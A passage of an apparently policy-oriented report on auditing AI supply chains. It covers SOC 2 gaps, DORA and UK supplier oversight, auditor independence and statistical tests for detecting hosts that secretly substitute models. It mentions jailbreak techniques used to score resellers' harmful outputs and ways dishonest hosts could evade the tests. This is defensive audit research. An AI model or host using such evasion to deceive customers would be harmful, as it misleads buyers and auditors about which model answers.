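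Integration can also make good controls easier to implement. The Board praised a method in which a provider records every token it issues and rejects any others, which would have blocked the forged tokens. Google has rebuilt its identity system largely around this method. The Board noted that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity system, so an integrated company can protect itself in a way that separate firms cannot.

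A company that buys another can take on its security weaknesses. The same hackers had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer who joined when Microsoft bought the networking firm Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes this break-in probably led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence. The Board recommended that large companies check the firms they buy for existing break-ins, so an auditor would have reason to ask how SpaceX checked xAI when it took over the company.

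### Copies of the weights in several clouds

Similar gaps can weaken a developer's claim that it protects its model weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's published rules for managing the dangers of its models. At one security level, the October 2024 version required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This requirement is more precise than a general promise of security, but outsiders would still need evidence that the partner's safeguards worked.

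Anthropic and Amazon could both have clean reports from ordinary SOC 2 audits although no auditor had checked who could copy Anthropic's model weights. If Anthropic's report carved out Amazon, Anthropic's auditor would not test Amazon's controls for that report. Amazon's auditor might test whether Amazon staff can read customers' files, because Amazon promises customers that they cannot. But that audit might not cover a private promise to Anthropic about who may copy the weights.

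Adding sites may add little audit work if they share the same controls. If ten data centres share one system for granting and recording access, an auditor needs to test that system thoroughly once and visit some of the sites. If the same ten belonged to four cloud companies, the auditor would have to examine four access systems, four ways of vetting staff and four sets of logs. A developer that rents from four clouds may therefore be harder to audit than one that owns more data centres.

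Vertical integration's effect on security is less clear. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights through a developer's own access system. If the developer used four independent clouds with the same risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise to nearly 8 percent. But an experienced cloud company may protect its machines better than a developer opening its first data centre. If the chance at each cloud were only 0.5 percent, the total would be about 2 percent, the same as for the single system. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the data to replace them.

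Separate suppliers limit the damage from some thefts. A key stolen from Microsoft could open almost any mailbox on its email service, but not mailboxes at Google. Using several clouds does not limit the damage from a theft of model weights, because each cloud that serves the model holds a complete copy.

A developer could reduce the auditor's work by putting the weights in a small, separate part of each cloud and asking for an inclusive audit of that part alone. Encryption could also help, if the machines release the key only after hardware attestation confirms which software they are running. Either way, the auditor would want a list of every copy of the weights and should compare it with each cloud's records, since the developer's list might omit a forgotten test copy.

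### What SOC 2 does not test

None of the five SOC 2 categories covers whether an AI model behaves safely. The closest in name is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. For a hosted model, the auditor might check that each request reaches the right model and that the answer returns to the right customer. The answer could be false or contain instructions for writing malicious software without affecting the auditor's opinion.

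If a customer asks a host whether its model refuses to help with fraud and the host replies with a SOC 2 report, the host has not answered the question.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the compliance company Secureframe, explains that the draft adds AI risks to many of the points that auditors consider under each criterion. If the AICPA adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. A separate proposal would update the rules for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

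The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are developing a different certification for AI products themselves. The partners describe it as an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy reported that it was still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

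## What rules and studies on outsourcing show about inspecting suppliers

An insurer that reads a hosting provider's SOC 2 report can decide for itself whether the gaps matter. The insurer's financial auditor has less freedom and, if an outside firm runs the insurer's payroll, must find adequate evidence that the payroll figures are right or withhold a clean opinion. European law goes further. It requires banks and insurers to secure inspection rights over their technology suppliers and lets regulators inspect the largest suppliers directly.

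### When a financial auditor depends on a supplier

Auditors of US listed companies follow PCAOB's *AS 2601*, and British auditors follow the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), the UK version of an international standard. Under both, the auditor first looks at how the client checks its supplier. For example, if an insurer recalculates a sample of payslips every month and compares the totals with its payroll firm's reports, the auditor can test those checks and may never need to contact the payroll firm.

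When the client's own checks are too weak, its auditor usually turns to a report by the payroll firm's auditor. This report is similar to a SOC 2 report but covers controls that affect financial accounts, and it also comes in type 1 and type 2 versions. The client's auditor has to consider whether the other auditor is competent and whether the tests are relevant to the figures in question. A type 1 report helps only in planning the audit. Under the UK standard, even a type 2 report gives no evidence that the controls worked in the current year if all its tests fall outside that year.

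If the payroll firm has no report, the auditor can ask it for information, visit and test its controls, or have another auditor do so. Requests normally go through the insurer, and the payroll firm can refuse a visit unless its contract allows one. If none of this produces enough evidence, the PCAOB expects the auditor either to qualify the opinion, naming the part of the accounts that the evidence does not support, or to disclaim it, giving no opinion. Under the UK standard, the choice depends on how widely the possible errors could affect the accounts.

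The same applies if the payroll firm keeps its records with a cloud company and its report excludes that company. If the cloud company's work matters to the accounts, the insurer's auditor must apply the whole standard to it as well. The person who signs a financial audit is responsible for filling such a gap, whereas readers of a SOC 2 report have to notice it themselves.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2601, a customer's auditor may use the supplier's report but may not cite it as part of the basis for the opinion, so the auditor cannot share responsibility for that opinion. The rules on fraud are weaker. If a payroll firm's auditor discovers that the firm's managers have been stealing from customers, the auditor should ask the managers whether they have told the customers, then go to the firm's audit committee, and then consider resigning. The standard has no instruction to warn the customers directly.

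The UK standard also contains a test for evidence from a second firm. If a pension fund uses one company to choose its investments and another to hold them, and each keeps its own records, the auditor can compare the two. But if the fund keeps no records and the auditor asks the company holding the investments to confirm a balance, the answer only repeats that company's own records, so it is not reliable evidence by itself. Similarly, if an AI developer kept no count of its own of the requests that a reseller handled, a letter from the reseller confirming the number would add little.

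According to the UK standard, using a supplier can raise or lower the risk of errors in a company's accounts. It can lower the risk when, for instance, the company lacks the expertise or computer systems to do the work properly itself. A small AI developer that moves from its own servers to an experienced cloud company could gain better controls while its auditor loses direct access to them.

### Inspection rights that a bank must demand

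The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, uses contracts to address that loss of access. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties whatever it outsources. The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services and show it to its supervisor on request.

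The strictest terms apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's business or its compliance with the law. Suppose our insurer is in the EU and uses a hosted AI model to decide which medical claims to pay. Its contract with the host would have to give the insurer, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They could copy relevant documents on site if these were critical to the host's operations, and no other contract could limit these rights in practice. The host would have to cooperate with inspections, and the insurer would need the right to end the contract if it meant the supervisor could no longer supervise the insurer effectively.

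Even an insurer with little bargaining power can insist on these terms, because a host that refuses them cannot lawfully serve any EU bank or insurer in an important function. But for technically complex services, DORA also requires the insurer to use auditors with the right skills, and few insurers employ people who could examine how a host stores and serves a large model.

The "unrestricted" right to inspect also has an exception. If an inspection would affect the rights of the host's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Hosts usually serve many customers from the same machines, so they could invoke this exception often and offer, for example, a report they had commissioned themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) lists the kinds of assurance a financial firm can use when it selects a supplier. These include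 the firm's own audit, independent reports that the supplier requested, certificates and even the supplier's internal audits. The firm should use more than one where appropriate.

The rules treat long chains of suppliers separately. The contract must state whether the host may subcontract an important service and in which countries the work and data will be. Before signing, the insurer must assess whether a long or complex chain would impair monitoring by the insurer or its supervisor. Under a 2025 rule reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on subcontracting ICT services* (2025), the host stays responsible for services that its subcontractors provide. The insurer may still be unable to see beyond the host, which is the accountability horizon described in the earlier discussion of supply chains. But it must ask how far the chain goes, and the host must answer for all of it.

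### One audit for many customers

A host with 500 financial customers could in theory face 500 inspections a year. The Commission's regulation therefore lets firms organise pooled audits, in which several customers audit the same supplier together. They can also pool technical tests, including simulated attacks. Each firm remains responsible for how it uses the results.

Pooled audits save money, but whether they detect more than separate audits depends on whether customers would share their separate findings. As an invented example, suppose five insurers use the same host, and a separate audit by any one of them would find a given flaw with probability 0.3. If all five audited separately and shared everything they found, the chance that at least one would find the flaw is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83. This assumes that the five audits are independent, which is unlikely if they all follow the same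 checklist. If the insurers kept their findings to themselves, as confidentiality clauses often require, each would have only a 0.3 chance of learning about the flaw. A pooled audit with a larger team might find it with probability 0.6, which is better than separate audits without sharing but worse than separate audits with full sharing.

In AI, pooled audits seem most useful for the layers that many developers and customers share. Four developers that rent from the same cloud company could pay for one joint audit of who can access model weights on its machines. An integrated developer with a private data centre has no other developers to share such an audit with, though its customers could still jointly audit the service they buy.

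### Direct oversight of the biggest suppliers

Even a pool of insurers has little leverage over Amazon, so DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. To choose these suppliers, the authorities gathered data from financial firms' contract registers, assessed with national supervisors how much the financial sector depended on each supplier and how easily it could switch to another, and heard the suppliers' objections, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the securities authority.

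ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on 18 November, names 19 suppliers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the data-centre companies Equinix and InterXion, and Bloomberg and SAP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare are not on the list. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and an outage there on the day the list was published cut off many ChatGPT users.

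One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, summon representatives, enter premises and seal records. It normally gives notice of an inspection but can skip it if notice would defeat the purpose. A supplier that obstructs these powers faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total.

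The penalty does not apply if the supplier lets the inspectors in and then ignores what they recommend. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why not. If its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer can name it publicly. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks and insurers to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would be severe for a supplier that half the sector relies on, and the law requires supervisors to consider whether it would disrupt the banks' business. FedRAMP's reviewers could not bring themselves to refuse Microsoft, and a European supervisor would find it just as hard to issue such an order.

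Regulators' power to inspect suppliers outside the EU is also limited. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months for financial firms to keep using it. But the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object. Otherwise, it must work from the facts it has and record the consequences of not inspecting. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

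The British regime took effect in January 2025, the same month as DORA, but its first designations came later and its list is shorter than DORA's. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", usually on the recommendation of the financial regulators. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee these firms together. They can gather information, assess resilience and make and enforce rules for the firms, according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The Treasury made the first four designations on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, and five more on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*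 (2026).

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | 18 November 2025 | 13 July 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | 19 on the first list | 9 by 17 November 2026 |
| What regulators oversee | Mainly services that support financial firms' important functions | Systemic services to the financial sector only |
| Cloud companies on the list | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four |
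| Who remains responsible for supplier risk | The financial firm | The financial firm |

UK and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on cross-border oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The UK regulators are still deciding how to pay for their oversight and are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

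In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The nine companies on the list include the cloud providers, but none whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but their designations cover only systemic services to finance.

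### Suppliers inside the same group

When a bank buys computing from a sister company, DORA's contract rules treat that company as an outside supplier. In its regulation, the Commission acknowledges that the risks may differ but applies the same requirements. The bank therefore needs a written contract with audit rights, and decisions on price and other terms must be objective. If the service is important, the bank must also include it in its audit plan and have it independently reviewed.

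For direct oversight, DORA takes the opposite approach. The authorities may not designate a supplier that serves only its own group. This makes some sense, since supervisors already oversee the bank the supplier belongs to, and the supplier's failure would not take down dozens of unrelated banks.

A rule for AI developers could borrow the contract requirement. Google would then need a written agreement between the unit that trains Gemini and the unit that runs the data centres, defining which logs to keep and giving an outside auditor the right to see them. An integrated developer would then have some of the documents that a modular one produces in the ordinary course of business. But both units would answer to the same chief executive, and neither would have much reason to complain if the other broke the terms. The exemption from direct oversight would be a poor model, because AI developers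 generally have no supervisor of the kind a bank has. With that exemption, an integrated developer could avoid scrutiny by doing the work itself.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Inspection rights are of little use if the inspector has a reason to overlook problems. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team remeasured some of the same chimneys and pipes to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more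 if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Pollution also fell modestly at the plants they audited, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants.

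The trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses. It also took place where false reports were routine. Large accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal than small environmental laboratories do, but the SOC 2 reports that differ only in the client's logo suggest that reputation does not always prevent false reporting.

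An auditor hired by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, whether the AI developer is integrated or relies on suppliers. An integrated developer hires an auditor for its whole stack and can choose a lenient one. In a modular stack, each supplier usually hires its own auditor, so a developer that relies on four suppliers' reports relies on four auditors with the same conflict. DORA has a similar weakness in its exception for microenterprises, the smallest financial firms, which may delegate their inspection rights to an independent auditor that the supplier appoints.

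However, a modular stack also offers a solution, because a buyer can insist on choosing and paying its supplier's auditor, as DORA allows banks to do. Anthropic could appoint an auditor to examine Amazon's handling of its weights. When SpaceX uses its Memphis data centres for its own models, there is no buyer, so only a regulator, an investor or a large customer of Grok could appoint the auditor. A central pool like Gujarat's would work for either arrangement, but somebody would have to make developers pay into it.

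### A missing record at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel tore off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines fit an extra exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the aircraft left Boeing's factory.

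Spirit AeroSystems, a separate company, had built the fuselage in Kansas and shipped it to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there found faulty rivets beside the plug, and Spirit's repair staff at the factory were responsible for replacing them. Somebody opened the plug to give them room, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place. Nobody created that record. The plug went back without its bolts, and nobody inspected it.

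Investigators worked this out from records kept for other reasons. Boeing's system contained an entry about the rivets, and a photograph that Boeing employees had shared in a message showed the plug closed with bolts missing. The factory's system had recorded over the security video from those days. The NTSB never established who had opened the plug.

The missing document was Boeing's responsibility, under its own procedure and in its own factory. In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight on removing parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for not making Boeing fix repeated lapses in the same procedure. The case still gives some reason to avoid splitting work between firms, because the plug would have stayed shut if Spirit's rivets had been sound, and the handover gave each company reason to assume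 that the other had the work under control.

Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025, taking back much of a business it had sold 20 years earlier. Fuselage production and final assembly are now under one management, which can impose a single system of records and need not argue with a supplier over who pays for a repair. The merger does not by itself ensure that workers complete those records. It might also remove some evidence, because two companies that may later dispute a bill have a reason to write down each defect. Accidents like this one are so rare that it will take many years to tell from them whether the merger helped.

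An AI company could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a cloud company's engineers are repairing the machines that serve a developer's model, and the developer's staff switch off a misuse filter for an hour so that test requests can get through. If nobody records the change, nothing prompts anyone to check that the filter came back on. An auditor who only asks whether the filter is running today would miss the problem if somebody had since turned it back on. The auditor should ask for a list of every time staff switched off a safeguard and compare it with both firms' repair records for the same dates.

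### What carries over to AI

The financial auditor's duty to qualify an opinion would be the easiest rule to borrow because it needs no new law or technology. Under that rule, an auditor checking that a developer monitors misuse on every channel would have to name in the opinion any cloud provider from which they got no evidence. Today an AI auditor's duties depend largely on the contract with the developer.

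The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already covers some AI services through their customers. If an EU bank depends on a model bought through Amazon Bedrock for an important function, the bank must have inspection rights, and the Lead Overseer can examine that part of Amazon's service. But DORA concerns whether a service is secure and available and whether customers can leave it. An inspector could find that Bedrock protects the bank's data well and restarts quickly after a power cut without learning whether the model helps people commit fraud. Training is even harder to inspect, since a training run in Texas or Tennessee does not serve any European bank, and inspectors would need the owner's consent to visit.

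Tests of hosted models can be repeated much like the measurements in Gujarat, because a second tester can send the same questions to the same service a week later. A training run is more like the Boeing repair, because once it is over, an auditor has only the records that people kept at the time. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would leave little to check. For claims about training, rules on how long to keep records would therefore matter more than rules on who pays the auditor.

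Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign among them. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them. If only three firms were qualified and two already did other work for the developer, choosing among them at random would remove much less of the conflict of interest.

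## Testing whether a hosted or resold model is the one advertised

Customers learn little from a developer's safety tests on a model if their requests go to a different one. Suppose our insurer pays a small host to run Moonshot's Kimi. The host could save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantised copy of Kimi, with its weights rounded to take up less memory. The insurer would see only plausible text. Researchers have developed tests that don't need the host's cooperation, but most need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison.

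### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and a single odd answer is weak evidence that a service is running a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing many answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a reference copy, such as published weights running on the auditor's own computer, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one source.

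The test first needs a measure of similarity, k, between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which both answers have the same token. They then calculated a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(service, service) − 2 × average k(reference, service)

If both sets of answers come from the same source, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, on average, and the true MMD is zero. Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 percent of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14 percent, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10 percent. The MMD is then 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

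Chance alone can move the result away from zero. To judge whether 0.06 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers and then, perhaps 1,000 times, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the MMD. If only three splits give a value of 0.06 or more, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each of the two sources being compared. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Its median chance of detecting a quantised or watermarked copy was 77.4 percent. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text.) The test almost always detected a completely different model but was less reliable for closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75 percent of the time.

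In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of which was one Llama model at one hosting company. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Together AI's passed. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI. A failure does not show what the host changed. It might have quantised the model, watermarked its answers or set it up incorrectly.

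### Mixing in a cheaper model

A dishonest host can make detection much harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for a random share s of requests, the true MMD falls to s² times its value under full substitution. At a share of 20 percent, the MMD is only 4 percent of that value, and the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

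Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found this effect with a quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate.

Other checks did no better against a quantised model:

- **Asking the model what it is.** Models often knew the name of their family but seldom their size or precision, and a host can add a hidden instruction that tells the model to give a false name.
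- **Running a standard exam.** One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8 percent.
- **Turning off the randomness.** Answers from several hosts never exactly matched the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

A host might also recognise the prompts of a well-known benchmark and send only those to the genuine model. The best software method that Cai and colleagues tried compares the hosted model's token probabilities with those of a reference copy. Many hosts do not reveal these probabilities, and the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model.

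### Looking for individual odd answers

Averaging hides a small share of substituted answers, so a newer test examines each answer separately. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the published weights on their own machine and measure how surprising each of the service's answers is to that model. For a token with probability p, the surprise is −log p. The score for a whole answer is:

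z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation of the surprise

A score above 3 means that the advertised model would rarely write such an answer. However, honest hosts can also produce surprising text because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses. The researchers first find the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes most differences that affect every answer. They then count the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many such answers to allow, they count how many the genuine model produces under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In their main tests, the limit was between five and eight out of 200.

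The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a host substituted another model for 10 percent of requests, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, caught no substitutions at that 10 percent rate when Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same legitimate settings.

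The test has two weaknesses. On long answers, it caught a switch to the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, no more than 7 percent of the time. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions to every request, although nothing suggested that this host was using another model.

Even a developer's own service may not behave like its published weights. The developer of one tested model applies a repetition penalty. When the researchers left such penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the developer's service up to 27 percent of the time.

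### Using the developer's service as the reference

An auditor can't run the weights of a closed model such as Claude, but can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to pick from a short list, such as a few numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequency of each choice works as a fingerprint. The researchers send each of five such prompts 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted service.

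They tested 16 models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, by substituting each for every other. For four models they studied in detail, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time. An audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so the insurer could afford to repeat it every day.

As with the other tests, an honest reseller can fail this one by adding instructions or changing settings. A dishonest reseller could learn to recognise the five prompts and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an audit may then find a different share of substituted answers than ordinary customers receive. An auditor could hide the test prompts among real requests. An insurer with thousands of claims to process could do this more convincingly than an outside researcher.

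### An audit of unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of possible fraud comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services, which were used in 187 research papers. Individuals without a clear public identity ran 15 of the services.

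The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in total. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

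The researchers tested the tool on six endpoints they built, three that served the advertised model and three that did not. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed the others 5 percent of the time. The test by Gao and colleagues had a similar false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent but missed 18.7 percent of substitutions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of questions on a medical licensing exam correctly through the official service but only about 37 percent through each of the three unofficial ones. The fingerprinting tool still identified the model correctly on all three, so a test of identity alone would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or cut back to save money.

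The tool also matched two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than expected from such a weak model. The tool may have correctly detected a difference but misidentified the model that replaced GPT-5.

Models' answers were sometimes less harmful and sometimes more harmful through the unofficial services than through the official ones. The researchers used known techniques to trick models into answering harmful requests, then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning greater harm. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the unofficial ones. Under another, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one of the unofficial services. A researcher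 who tested Gemini through an unofficial service would therefore have concluded that it was safer than it was.

More expensive endpoints were no closer to the official ones, so price did not indicate quality. The three services are not a random sample of the 17 or of all resellers, and the findings do not apply to authorised channels such as Amazon Bedrock. The researchers also stress that a fingerprint match does not prove which model is running or that the operator meant to deceive anyone.

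### Honest hosts that fail the test

Moonshot AI has a reason to check the companies that host its Kimi models, because customers may blame Kimi for a host's mistakes. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. The test focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to search the web. An agent that makes a faulty tool call may be unable to finish its task.

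The verifier measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does. Its score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's model also made, with recall R, the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's model also made:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If a host's model makes 1,000 tool calls, Moonshot's makes 1,250, and 800 match, then P is 0.80, R is 0.64 and F1 is 0.71. The verifier also measures how many of the host's tool calls have the correct format. The table gives some of the November 2025 results for one version of the model, Kimi K2 0905.

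| Service or software | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,274 | 100% | 84% on average when repeated |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM (free hosting software) | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot's API agreed with its own earlier answers 84 percent of the time on average, so Moonshot treats 80 percent as acceptable. For another version, Kimi K2 Thinking, the average was 76 percent and the pass mark was 73 percent. An auditor who required a perfect match would have failed Moonshot's own API.

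A low score can come from ordinary software faults rather than a cheaper model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a contributor to the project describes an investigation that found such faults in vLLM. The contributor ran the genuine Kimi weights on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's API produced 1,286 on the same test.

The main fault was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. That text should end with a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. vLLM ignored the setting that adds the marker because Kimi's software had not declared it explicitly, which vLLM required for security reasons. The model then often continued the user's message instead of answering it. A second fault inserted stray characters into the text whenever an earlier message was empty. A third made vLLM discard tool calls whose labels differed slightly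 from the official format.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, but vLLM did not prevent them. Moonshot's API also corrects badly labelled calls from earlier in the conversation before the model sees them. The published weights include neither the Enforcer nor this correction step.

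The investigation may explain other results in the verifier's table. Four commercial hosts, including Together, had between 72 and 73 percent of their calls in the correct format, close to vLLM's 76 percent. They may have lacked something like the Enforcer, although the scores do not prove it. Nebius, whose model made only half as many tool calls as Moonshot's, would need a different explanation.

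Moonshot later released a broader set of checks alongside Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the strange results users reported to incorrect settings, such as the wrong temperature. The new process checks settings first, then runs longer tests, including one intended to catch the effects of quantisation. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers encounter them. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, so it costs far more than a simple identity test, which costs a few cents.

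Moonshot has a conflict of interest because it competes with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) uses an outside evaluation to promote the company's own API. But others can repeat the test, because Moonshot has published half of the prompts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version, compares any host with stored answers to 2,000 of them. Publishing the prompts also makes it easier for hosts to cheat. Moonshot could look for this by checking whether a host does much better on the published half than on the unpublished half.

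### Who can supply a reference copy

These tests make modular stacks easier to verify. Because Kimi's weights are public, an auditor can compare a host's model with a private copy or with the versions served by other hosts or Moonshot. If the insurer suspects its host, it can run the comparison without permission from the host or Moonshot. It can also run its safety tests on the published weights, then check that its host is running the same model.

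For a closed model, the reference has to come from a seller. Anthropic sells Claude through its own API and three clouds, so a customer can compare them, but a mismatch will not show which one is at fault. A match is also weak evidence about safety, because every seller's copy comes from Anthropic and the copies would still match if Anthropic had supplied a different version from the one it tested.

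If a developer is the only seller of its model, customers can compare the model's current answers only with its earlier ones, a use that Gao and colleagues suggested for their test. This might reveal a change, but the developer may have had a good reason for it. It would not reveal that the service had differed from the advertised model from the start.

| Arrangement | Available reference | What a mismatch shows |
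|---|---|---|
| Published weights, several hosts | The customer's own copy | The host's model or settings differ from the published ones |
| Closed model, several sellers | The other sellers | At least one seller has changed something |
| Closed model, one seller | The service's earlier answers | Something has changed since the last test |

This advantage applies only to checking which model is running. Splitting the work among hosts also creates more opportunities for the faults that the tests detect. When Moonshot serves Kimi itself, it also writes the template and the software around the model, and in that setup every tool call had the correct format.

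### What Anthropic's customers could see

An integrated service can also go wrong without anyone changing the model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran its own API but also sold Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so the case allows a comparison between channels.

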